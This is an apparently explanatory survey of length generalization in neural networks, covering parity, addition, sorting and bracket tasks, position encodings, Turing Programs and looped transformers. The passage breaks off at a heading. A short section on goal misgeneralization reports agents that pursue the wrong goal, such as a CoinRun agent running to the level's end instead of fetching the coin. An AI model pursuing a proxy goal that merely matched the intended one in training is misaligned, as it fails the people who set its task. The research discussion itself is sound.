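# Length Generalization as Evidence of What Neural Networks Learn: Intended Algorithms, Shortcuts and Goals

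## Why longer inputs test what a network has learned

A neural network shows length generalization when it is trained on inputs of length at most *L* and then correctly solves problems longer than *L* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*). Most of the research uses tasks defined by a fixed rule, such as adding numbers or sorting a list. The rule gives the correct answer, or ground truth, for inputs of any length. Networks often master such tasks at the training lengths but fail on longer inputs. A network that fails this way may have learned the rule but executed it badly, or it may have learned a different rule that happened to give the same answers on short inputs.

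### Networks, training and four tasks

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. It applies the formula to examples with known answers, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, then repeats these steps many thousands of times. Nobody writes the rule for addition into the network. The examples rule out many settings of the weights, but many usually remain. Inductive bias is whatever makes training favour one rule over another that fits the data equally well. The architecture and the training settings contribute to it, and so does chance, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A number called the seed fixes both.

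A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It combines each symbol with its hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers, using the same weights at every step, so a longer input only requires repeating the same operation more times. This makes it well suited to imitating a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that also reads one symbol at a time and updates its state after each.

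A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, processes all the symbols (tokens) in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer contains attention, which lets every position collect information from other positions. The network scores those positions, a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Attention alone captures little about the order of tokens, so designers usually add a position encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. The usual kind of transformer writes a longer answer one token at a time, appending each token to the input and running again. It can write out intermediate steps before the answer in the same way, a practice known as chain of thought or a scratchpad. Without such steps,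 a six-layer transformer applies the same six layers of computation whether the string has ten symbols or ten thousand.

Four tasks recur in this research. Addition takes two numbers written as digits and returns their sum. The hard part is the carry, which can run through every digit, as in 381 + 619 = 1000, an example from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023). Sorting takes a list such as 4, 12, 3, 7 and returns 3, 4, 7, 12. Parity asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, so the answer for 01101 is "odd". The bracket task, which formal language theory calls Dyck-1, asks whether a string of brackets is properly nested. The string (()) passes and )( fails, although each has as many opening brackets as closing ones. An algorithm can solve this task by tracking depth, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each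 closing bracket. It accepts the string if the depth never drops below zero and ends at zero.

### One training set, several rules

Suppose a network is trained to label bit strings by parity, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s. It trains on all 2,097,150 strings of length 1 to 20 and labels every one correctly. At least three procedures would produce that score. One keeps a running odd/even state and flips it at each 1. Another counts the 1s and looks up the count in a table that runs from 0 to 20. A third looks up the whole string in a table with an entry for each training string. Two 25-bit strings, one with at most twenty 1s and one with more, can distinguish the three procedures.

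| Procedure | Any string of 1 to 20 bits | 25 bits, 12 of them ones | 25 bits, 23 of them ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running odd/even state | correct | even (correct) | odd (correct) |
| Table from count to answer | correct | even (correct) | no entry for 23 |
| Full lookup table | correct | no entry | no entry |

A real network always outputs something, so "no entry" means that the training data did not determine the output, though it may still be correct by luck. A training set is ambiguous when two or more different rules fit it perfectly, as they do here. Adding more short strings cannot remove the ambiguity, because the training set already contains all of them.

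Which long strings are tested matters as much as how long they are. Of the 33,554,432 strings of 25 bits, only 15,276 contain more than 20 ones, where the count table's entries stop. The table would therefore score above 99.95% on random 25-bit strings, and a tester might well conclude that the network had learned parity. At 40 bits, the table has no entry for about 44% of strings.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, ran almost exactly this experiment. They trained several transformer variants on parity with strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. All the variants behaved like the count table. They gave correct answers for some longer strings when the number of ones had appeared in training, but failed when it was higher than any in training.

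The usual test in machine learning would have missed this, because it is an in-distribution test, which uses fresh examples from the same source as the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had sorted the pictures by location. Only an out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs from a different source, revealed this rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that people can disagree about which rule was the intended one for the pictures. Parity avoids this problem, since the intended rule is not in dispute and anyone can compute the right answer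 for a string of any length.

Longer inputs are also more likely to include cases that are allowed but rare among short inputs. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 distinct integers. Every network reached a measured accuracy of 100% at that length, yet some could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive integers, even a short one. Random lists of 16 are almost never consecutive runs, so the accuracy measurement did not reveal the defect. As lists grow, the gaps between neighboring numbers in sorted order shrink, and when a list contains every number in the vocabulary, every gap is one. In this case, testing on longer lists exposed a fault that was already present at the training length.

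### Functions, algorithms and two senses of "shortcut"

A function pairs inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a procedure for computing a function, and one function can have many algorithms. Two algorithms for parity are flipping a state at every 1, and counting the 1s and checking whether the total is divisible by two. They agree on every string, so a test that looks only at answers cannot distinguish them. The 21-entry table stops at 20, so it computes a different function, which matches parity wherever the table has an entry. The intended algorithm is any procedure that gives the correct answer at every length, up to stated limits of precision, whether or not a person would use it.

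The literature uses "shortcut" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Geirhos and colleagues use it for a rule that does well on in-distribution tests but fails on others. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, use it for a computation that reproduces an automaton exactly in far fewer layers than the input has steps. Counting all the ones at once and then taking the remainder is a shortcut in this second sense, and it is correct. Calling such a computation a "shallow parallel solution" is less confusing and leaves "shortcut" for a rule that fits the training data but gives wrong answers elsewhere.

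Liu and colleagues point out that a partly learned parallel solution can fail in the same way as a shortcut. A transformer that computes parity by counting ones must learn whether each count is odd or even, and it learns this only for the counts that occur in training. Their trained transformers lost accuracy on parity as the counts became more unusual, while recurrent networks kept perfect accuracy on the same task.

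### Four explanations of failure on long inputs

A network that fails on long inputs may have learned a rule other than the intended one, or it may have learned the intended rule but execute it imprecisely. Its architecture may be unable to represent the rule at all lengths. The input format or position encoding may also fail before the network can apply the rule. Accuracy that falls with length is compatible with all four explanations, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

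When a network's errors depend on some feature other than length, they reveal that it has learned a different rule from the intended one. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested for this by fixing every parity input at 30 bits and varying only the number of ones, with 10 to 20 ones in training and 1 to 30 in testing. Accuracy was 100% on the training counts and no better than guessing on the others. Because the length never changed, neither unfamiliar positions nor a weakness that appears only as inputs grow can explain the result.

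Softmax is a well-understood source of imprecise execution. Suppose attention must pick one item out of *n*, and the right item's score exceeds every other score by δ. Its weight is then e^δ / (e^δ + *n* − 1), which shrinks as *n* grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this dilution is unavoidable in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, because its scores stay within fixed bounds. They also measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores in the language model Gemma 2B and found an average of 5.69. With a lead of that size, the right item still ranks first, but its weight falls from 95% among 16 items to about 7% among 4,096.

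In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained networks to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16. One version fell to 42% accuracy on sets of 4,096. Without changing the weights, Mohsenvand then replaced the soft average with an exact reading, which keeps only the best-scoring candidates and a count of how many tie. The same network was then right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size tested, so it had learned the correct comparisons, and the averaging had caused the errors.

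If sharpening a network's attention doesn't fix its errors, that is weaker evidence about what it learned than a successful fix would be, because the network may be imprecise in other ways. Mohsenvand identifies two: learned scores may be slightly off, by amounts that matter only when thousands of items have close scores, and a network that passes a continuous state from one loop to the next may drift. Veličković and colleagues also warn that switching a trained transformer to exact selection can lower its accuracy, because the wrong item sometimes has the top score.

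For tasks with many steps, the error rate per step also helps distinguish small errors adding up from a procedure breaking down. A procedure that is right 99.9% of the time at each step finishes 20 steps correctly 98% of the time but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time, even though the rule hasn't changed. Anil and colleagues found a roughly constant error rate per step in a language model they trained with worked examples in its input. In models trained without them, the rate jumped abruptly, which looks more like a breakdown of the procedure.

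Some researchers reject the idea that a network can learn a rule but execute it imprecisely. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a network that still makes mistakes on exact tasks like addition cannot have learned the rule, only a statistical pattern that tends to agree with it on the training data. Part of the dispute is over what "learned the rule" means. The argument is sound if the phrase refers to the function the complete network computes, and by that standard Mohsenvand's 42% network had not learned to find a maximum. But that network is a counterexample if the phrase refers to the procedure in the weights. The second reading is more useful for predicting what a network will do on the next input and for deciding how to fix it.

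Whether an architecture can represent a rule has to be settled by proof, which can take the form of an explicit construction. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, show that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity at every length. A one-layer transformer must therefore fail at some length, whatever its training data and seed. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it recognizes parity at any length, and checked it on strings of up to 1,000 bits. When they trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads, the networks did not learn the task. An architecture can therefore represent a correct solution that training does not reach, so a failed training run is poor evidence of an architectural limit.

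A transformer can also fail on longer inputs because of its position encoding. If it was trained on 40 tokens, it has never used the signal for position 41, and its response to that signal may be arbitrary. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tested this by changing only the encoding in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*. They trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested on lengths from 41 to 500, but gave the training tokens random position numbers, in increasing order, from a range up to 2,048, so that the network saw large position numbers during training. When they randomized positions in the standard wave-shaped encoding, accuracy at sorting symbols from a small alphabet rose from 30% to 100%. Accuracy on parity, where guessing gives 50%, rose only from 50.5% to 52.6%.

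The same remedy solved one task but did almost nothing for the other, which is good evidence that the two failures had different causes. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, report further gains from drawing positions at random from a continuous range. The explanations can also be true at the same time. When Liu and colleagues shifted the positions at random during training, so that every test position had appeared in training, accuracy on longer inputs improved but was still not perfect.

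### Why success is also inconclusive

A good score on longer inputs excludes only the rules that would have failed on those inputs. When two numbers are added, for example, an incoming carry affects the next carry only where the two digits sum to nine. This happens one time in ten with random digits, so long carry chains are rare in random sums. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to add with the digits in normal order and with extra markers to label each digit's place. The networks did well on longer sums with random digits, but did not generalize at all to sums built to carry through every digit, where the chains were longer than any in training.

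Tests also cover only a limited range of lengths. A network that is right at twice the training length may fail at ten times, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that even controlled experiments have found only partial length generalization. In special cases, a proof can cover every length. Mohsenvand also trained layers to chain family relations such as "mother of", using a design that makes each trained layer a finite table. This allows checks that ordinary transformers do not come with. Two finite checks on the weights proved that all 23 layers that had learned the task were correct at every size, provided that the relations contain no cycles and that the language model in front of the layer reads the sentences correctly.

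### From rules to goals

In goal misgeneralization, a network acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This can happen even when the training signal is entirely correct, because more than one goal can earn a high score.

The question arises for goals because developers infer a system's goal from its behaviour, and during training a wrong goal can produce the same behaviour as the right one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe two settings of the weights that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data, a description that would also fit the parity example. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the system stops functioning, much as learning a different rule is distinct from learning the right rule and executing it badly. The best-known case of a wrong goal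 is an agent in the video game CoinRun that learned to run to the end of the level when its designers wanted it to fetch the coin.

In one of their examples, Shah and colleagues tested an agent on longer episodes than it was trained on. They trained it in a small grid world on episodes of 25 steps, where apples earned reward and shields gave protection from monsters. Monsters were almost always present during those 25 steps. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake.

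## Experiments that train on short inputs and test on long ones

Shah and colleagues tested their shield-collecting agent on episodes eight times as long as its training episodes. Researchers have run the same kind of test on formal languages and arithmetic for more than twenty years. The outcome has often depended as much on how they wrote the problem down as on the problem itself.

### Counting languages

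Many early experiments used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks with gates that control what the hidden state keeps and discards. A common task was to recognize the language *aⁿbⁿ*, which contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. To do this, a network has to count the a's and check that the same number of b's follow.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) collects the results, which conflict. Gers and Schmidhuber reported in 2001 that an LSTM trained on strings with *n* up to 30 was still correct at *n* = 1,000. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs with *n* up to 100 and found that they accepted strings outside the language by *n* = 256. Yet the same researchers had shown that an LSTM with suitable weights can count without limit.

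In 2019, Suzgun and colleagues trained LSTMs on bracket strings of up to 50 symbols, tested them on strings of up to 100, and concluded that the networks had learned the language. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2025) recounts how El-Naggar's group repeated that work and added much longer test strings, on which the networks failed. Errors appeared at lengths under 1,000, so testing at twice the training length had not been enough to support the 2019 conclusion.

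Rounding is unlikely to have caused these failures. Lan and colleagues note that even 16-bit numbers can store counts far larger than those at which the networks failed. The training objective is a more likely cause. El-Naggar's group found that, in simpler recurrent networks, the weights that make the network count exactly do not minimize the standard loss functions, so ordinary training does not converge to them.

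Lan and colleagues tried a different objective, minimum description length, which favours networks that fit the data and take little space to write down. One such network, trained on 500 strings with *n* up to 22, learned *aⁿbⁿ*, and they analysed it to show that it was correct for every *n*. The method failed on some other languages, possibly because its search missed the best network. Still, the success on *aⁿbⁿ* suggests that short strings contained enough information and that the LSTMs' inductive bias was at fault.

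Scoring can also hide a failure. Once the first b of an *aⁿbⁿ* string appears, the rest of the string is predictable. A network that predicts b at every step from then on isn't counting, but at *n* = 1,000 it gets about 99.9% of the predictable symbols right, missing only the end of the string.

### Fifteen tasks and five architectures

The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages by the memory a machine needs to recognize them. Regular languages, such as the set of binary strings with an odd number of ones, need only a finite automaton. Context-free languages need a stack, a pile of symbols where the machine can read only the top one. Context-sensitive languages need a tape whose length depends on the input, and the machine can read and rewrite any cell on it.

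Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks from these levels. The models included plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, transformers, and recurrent networks with an attached stack or tape. Training sequences had 1 to 40 symbols and test sequences had 41 to 500. The researchers scored each model by the percentage of output symbols it got right, averaged over the test lengths. They reported the best score from ten seeds and counted at least 90% as success.

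The table gives their scores for six tasks. Guessing scores 20% on bucket sort, which means sorting symbols from a small alphabet, and 50% on the other five.

| Task | Level | Recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
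| Binary addition | context-sensitive | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | context-sensitive | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Bucket sort | context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

For recurrent networks, the type of memory largely predicted success. Plain recurrent networks passed all four regular tasks but none at higher levels. Networks with a stack also passed three of the four context-free tasks, and networks with a tape passed all those tasks and four of the seven context-sensitive ones. LSTMs passed bucket sort, even though it is context-sensitive, because counting each symbol is enough to solve it.

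Transformers passed only two of the 15 tasks: bucket sort and a task that amounts to comparing the first symbol with the last. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the position encodings caused the failures. In a transformer trained to reverse strings, the first layer's activity looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at 150. Unfamiliar positions cannot fully explain the failure on parity, though, because the randomized positions of Ruoss and colleagues barely helped on that task.

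Delétang and colleagues report the best of ten seeds, which suits their question of whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. It does not show how often training finds that algorithm. They acknowledge that a failure means only that their training procedure found no suitable weights, and that a pass at 500 symbols does not prove correctness at every length.

Some of the successes were backed by further evidence from inside the network. The hidden states of a recurrent network trained on parity fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the running parity and the latest bit. Parity needs only two states, but the network's procedure is still recognizably the one that flips a state at every 1.

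### Fine-tuned language models

Those transformers were small and started from random weights. Anil and colleagues instead took Google's pretrained LaMDA language models, which ranged from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on parity strings of up to about 20 bits. All of the models did poorly on strings of up to 40 bits, and size made little difference.

A second task used short Python programs that set variables to true or false, and the model had to give the final value. The length of the longest chain of dependent variables predicted errors better than the number of lines did. Models could handle programs longer than any in training as long as the chains were no deeper. This is consistent with a parallel strategy, in which the network computes every variable whose inputs already have values, then the variables that depend on those, and so on. For such a network,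 the relevant measure of length is the depth of the chain, just as for parity it is the number of ones.

Learning rate and batch size also affected length generalization. Models with the same architecture and data, and almost the same loss at the training lengths, differed widely on longer strings. A developer who picks the model with the best in-distribution score therefore has almost no information about how well it will handle longer strings.

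Anil and colleagues then trained models to write out the running parity after every bit. This scratchpad should make each step trivial, but the models still failed on long strings. Padding the inputs, so that the total length and the distance to the relevant bit stayed close to those in training, helped only partly. On long strings, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, before small errors could have accumulated, so they had apparently not learned to find the right bit to read.

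The same kind of scratchpad worked much better without fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues described parity to a 128-billion-parameter model as a series of coin flips and put a few short worked examples in the prompt. The model followed the pattern for up to 20 flips with fairly high accuracy, so the difficulty of a single step does not explain why the fine-tuned models did worse.

### Position encodings

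An absolute position encoding gives each place in the sequence its own signal, while a relative encoding reflects how far apart two tokens are. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared one absolute encoding, three relative encodings and no encoding on ten tasks, with three seeds each. Most tasks used lengths up to 20 for training and up to 40 for testing.

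Across the ten tasks, transformers without any positional encoding ranked best. Those with the relative encoding from Google's T5 model, which learns how much to raise or lower attention at each distance, ranked close behind. Transformers with the absolute encoding generalized poorly, as did those with the rotary encoding that the language models PaLM and LLaMA use. Adding a scratchpad helped only on some tasks, and its format made a large difference.

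The transformers in this comparison can do without position signals because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and that restriction carries information about order. For example, if one part of the network spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the start token receives a weight of 1/2 at position 2, 1/3 at position 3 and 1/*t* at position *t*, so the weight reveals the position.

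Later work does not support a general ranking. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that the absolute encoding in this comparison was not trained at the later positions. The paper finds that when training covers all positions, the absolute encoding is more powerful than no encoding. On one version of the copying task, neither generalized to twice the training length. In a study of addition, described below, a newer relative encoding called FIRE clearly beat no encoding.

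One remedy is to vary the position encoding within the experiment. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) trains models of three sizes with nine position encodings on every task, using lengths from 8 to 32, and tests them on lengths up to 256. If all of these models fail on a task, the encoding is much less likely to be the cause.

### Reversed digits and index hints

The way people write addition is awkward for a network that produces one digit at a time from left to right. To write 381 + 619 = 1000, it must output the leading 1 before it has worked out any of the carries. If every number is reversed, the same sum becomes 183 + 916 = 0001, and each digit of the answer depends only on two input digits and the carry from the previous step.

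The network must also find which digits to add together. Index hints put a letter before each digit to mark its place, so 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. To add the tens, the network can find the two digits marked "a" without counting places.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, combined both formats with FIRE and randomized positions. They trained transformers with 25 million parameters on sums of up to 40 digits. Their best run got more than 98% of 100-digit sums entirely right, at 2.5 times the training length, compared with 1.5 times for the best earlier result in their comparison. Since one wrong digit makes a sum wrong, this accuracy corresponds to an error in about one digit in 5,000.

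The same training recipe did not work reliably. Ten networks received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and perfect accuracy at the training lengths. Their accuracy on longer sums varied widely, and two runs scored close to zero at 100 digits. Changing only the order of the data also changed the outcome. These ten runs show that the best one is not typical, but they are too few to show how outcomes are distributed.

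Extra size was no cure. A network with 5 million parameters reached 80% on 100-digit sums and beat one with 268 million. Longer training sums helped much more:

| Longest sum in training | Longest sum with good accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 |

Networks trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits often failed at 11 because they added digits next to the right ones, so they could add but could not reliably find the digits to add. When the better networks with FIRE were tested on 100-digit numbers, more than 90% of their errors were single wrong digits, spread over all positions, and carries caused no special trouble. These errors look more like occasional slips in a correct procedure than the result of a wrong rule.

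Even if the networks made no mistakes, the procedure would fail on numbers with more than 102 digits. Zhou, Alon and colleagues labeled the digits with hints from an ordered list of 102 symbols, so a 103-digit number would have no hint left for its last digit. The hints for each training sum started at a random point in the list, which meant that training could cover every hint even though no training sum had more than 40 digits.

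### Copying as a building block

Reversed digits and index hints are specific to arithmetic. Hou and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any algorithm, and they built it on copying, which transformers can learn to do on inputs much longer than those they were trained on.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) explains how a transformer can copy without keeping track of its place. The transformer looks in the original for the last few symbols it wrote, then writes the symbol that follows them there. Suppose the original is "ktramtre" and the transformer looks up two symbols at a time. After writing "kt", it finds "kt" in the original and adds "r". The last two symbols are now "tr", which occurs twice in the original, followed once by "a" and once by "e", so the lookup no longer determines the next symbol. Looking up three symbols works, because "ktr" and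 "mtr" each occur once.

If the network looks up runs of *n* symbols in a random string of length *L* over an alphabet of *D* symbols, the chance that a repeated run makes a lookup ambiguous is below *L*²/*Dⁿ*. For 1,000 letters from a 26-letter alphabet and *n* = 6, that bound is about 0.3%. Jelassi and colleagues designed a position encoding, Hard-ALiBi, to suit this method. Some parts of the network use only the latest few tokens, which form the run to look up. Others search the whole input without position information.

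Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Transformers with the Hard-ALiBi position encoding copied accurately far beyond the training length. The accuracy of LSTMs and Mamba, a newer design that also has a fixed-size memory, dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. But the transformers also failed when the researchers put long repeated runs into the strings. They had learned a shortcut that testing only on longer random strings would not have revealed.

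Hou and colleagues turned copying into a way of running algorithms, which they call Turing Programs. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, changes one symbol of its tape at each step and leaves the rest alone. Each step is therefore a copy of the previous line with a small edit. For 4324 + 139, the network writes these lines before the answer, 4463:

| Line | What has changed |
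|---|---|
| 432e+13j (1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 |
| 43c+1d (0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, nothing to carry |
| 4d+b (0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4, nothing to carry |
| e+^ (0,4463) | only the 4 is left |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits the network is adding. The brackets hold the carry and the result so far. The network needs only the previous line to write the next one, whereas the models of Anil and colleagues had to go back to the original string for each new bit.

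Hou and colleagues trained transformers with Hard-ALiBi on numbers of up to 50 digits. The transformers then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy and multiplied 100-digit numbers by one-digit or three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy. Results still varied considerably between five random seeds, though less than in the experiments of Zhou, Alon and colleagues. Hou and colleagues also trained transformers on ten randomly generated Turing machines. These transformers predicted the next step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times the training length, but they only had to predict one step at a time.

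People wrote the algorithm in these experiments, and the training data spelled out every step. The networks learned to carry out those steps on longer inputs. They never handled more than 500 tokens at once, the same limit as in training, because older text dropped out of their context as they generated more. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy sometimes fell at lengths only slightly beyond those in training, and that the written steps are too long for most practical uses.

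### Range borrowed from another task

Training a network on longer examples of a related task can also help it handle longer inputs on the original task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on reversed addition with up to 16 digits alongside two partial tasks with up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where the carries occur. The best networks could add numbers with well over 16 digits, often up to the longest lengths they could handle on the partial tasks. Networks trained only on addition failed soon after 16 digits.

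The same happened with string tasks and mazes. A control task that used the addition format but only copied the first number did not help, so seeing longer inputs was not enough by itself. The effect was strongest when the training lengths of the two tasks were within a factor of two of each other, and it again varied between seeds. Pretraining on ordinary text may help in a similar way. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, those with more pretraining did better on long sums and mazes.

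This is a weaker kind of length generalization than the term usually implies, because the inputs were longer than any the network had seen for addition but no longer than those it had seen for the partial tasks. The new range for addition often ended where the range of the partial tasks ended, which suggests that the tasks shared some mechanisms and that training lengths still limited them. A network that had learned an algorithm for addition at every length would have kept adding correctly beyond that range.

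### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same set of layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation on longer problems than an ordinary transformer, which has a fixed number of layers. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a typical test for such networks, training them on binary addition, brackets and other tasks at lengths below 20 and testing them at lengths from 20 to 60.

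In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied why looped transformers work beyond their training lengths and why they eventually fail. In their main task, the network starts from one entity and follows a chain of relations to another, such as from a person to an employer and then to the employer's city. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 12 tokens and gave them only the final answers.

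One of their two designs stores the current entity at a fixed position and replaces it on each loop. This worked on inputs of 15 tokens but had largely broken down at 30, where the network got the next entity right only 5.5% of the time on average between steps 12 and 19. When Liang and colleagues replaced the stored state with the state from a matching 20-token run and left the rest of the long input unchanged, accuracy on the next step rose to 83.6%. The network could still perform the step, but the state it was working from had decayed, which is the drift between loops that Mohsenvand warned of. Neither design reliably recovered from a mistake, so errors at single steps compounded on longer chains.

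Liang and colleagues also found the reverse, correct answers on long inputs without the intended steps. In another task, the network is meant to multiply a running number by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number *M*. If *M* is 50 and the inputs are 10 and 5, a starting number *s* becomes 10*s* + 1 and then 50*s* + 6, which leaves a remainder of 6 whatever *s* was. A network that detects such combinations can ignore everything before them. If *M* is prime, no combination of inputs from 1 to *M* − 1 has this effect.

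The results fit this explanation, with one exception. The design with a fixed storage position generalized to longer inputs for all five composite values of *M*, but for only one of the three primes, 11. With *M* = 50, it gave correct answers on long inputs, although the early running totals were hard to find in its internal states. Someone who saw only the answers might have concluded that it worked through the sequence step by step.

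### Learned or built in

The most complete success so far comes from a network with only 280 parameters. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research trained this looped transformer to evaluate logical expressions such as ((1 or 0) and (not 0)). On each loop, the network replaces the most deeply nested bracketed expressions with their values, so the example becomes (1 and 1) after one loop and 1 after two. It stops when no brackets remain.

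Training used expressions with one or two levels of nesting. In nine of ten runs, the network settled into an exact solution and then made no errors on 100 test expressions at each depth from 3 to 30. Slightly larger versions did equally well on modular arithmetic and on nested list operations, where the longest test had more than 41,000 tokens. Ito and colleagues also proved that a version with weights set by hand is correct at every depth. The direct evidence for the trained networks stops at depth 30, although they settle on discrete values, which may make an exhaustive check more feasible.

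Much of the algorithm was built into the network's design before training began. The design keeps a running count of bracket depth, selects the deepest level, confines attention to one bracketed group at a time, repeats the process and determines when to stop. The network had to learn which symbols raise and lower the count, which symbols should attend to which, and the value of each simple expression. The logical task has only ten simple expressions: four each for "and" and "or", and two for "not". All ten can appear in the training data at depth 1, and once the network handles them correctly, deeper expressions contain nothing new for it to learn.

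Ito and colleagues checked whether the brackets alone made the problem easy. They gave ordinary looped transformers the same bracketed inputs and the same training, and also specified how many loops to run. On the logical task, most of these networks mastered the training depths, but at depth 3 they averaged between 50% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The generalization to greater depth therefore came from the built-in structure.

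That structure also limits the network, since it requires complete brackets in the input and does not directly support long addition with carries. The stack and tape of Delétang and colleagues are a milder form of help, because they supply memory but the network must still learn how to use it. Index hints and Turing Programs provide help through the data instead.

These successes are weaker evidence about what training favours the more the design has already excluded competing rules, though the algorithm's origin doesn't matter to someone who only needs a reliable calculator. The 280-parameter network shows that training can fill in the missing parts of an almost complete algorithm. The parity result for plain recurrent networks is stronger evidence about learning, because those networks received only inputs and answers, and their design didn't include a rule for tracking odd and even.

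### What the test can and cannot establish

The interpretation of success on longer inputs depends on the choice of test strings, as with the copying networks, and on the training lengths. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) finds that some competing behaviours cannot be told apart below a certain length, which depends on the task. It also predicts that making training strings longer can be a better use of data than adding more short ones. This agrees with the addition results, where going from 30 to 40 training digits more than doubled how far the networks generalized.

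Failure on longer inputs supports a firmer conclusion than success does. A single reproducible error shows that the network as a whole has not learned the exact algorithm, provided that the task's rule covers the input and the evaluation has not cut off the input or the answer.

A low score on long inputs is not enough to identify the rule that the network learned. The network might add the wrong pairs of digits, or it might perform each step correctly on a decaying state. In the experiments above, recognizing the first fault required inspecting the misaligned digits, and recognizing the second required transplanting an internal state.

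## Theory of which algorithms extend to longer inputs

The experiments so far measured length generalization after training. A theory should predict it beforehand from the task, the architecture and the training data. This requires knowing whether a single setting of the weights can represent the rule at every length, whether training will select that setting over the others that fit the short inputs, and whether the network will still execute the rule exactly on longer inputs.

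### What one set of weights can represent

Complexity theorists place the problems that an ordinary transformer can solve in one pass through its fixed stack of layers in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of moderate size with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems at every input length, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Parity is in TC⁰, but researchers believe that two tasks discussed in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) are not: evaluating nested logical formulas, and tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements. If they are right, training cannot make a transformer do either task at every length unless it writes out intermediate steps or loops through its layers, as the network of Ito and colleagues did.

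The fact that a network can represent a rule is weak evidence that training will find it, as Chiang and Cholak showed with a parity network whose weights they set by hand. Most of the theory is therefore about which of the representable rules training selects.

### The RASP-L conjecture

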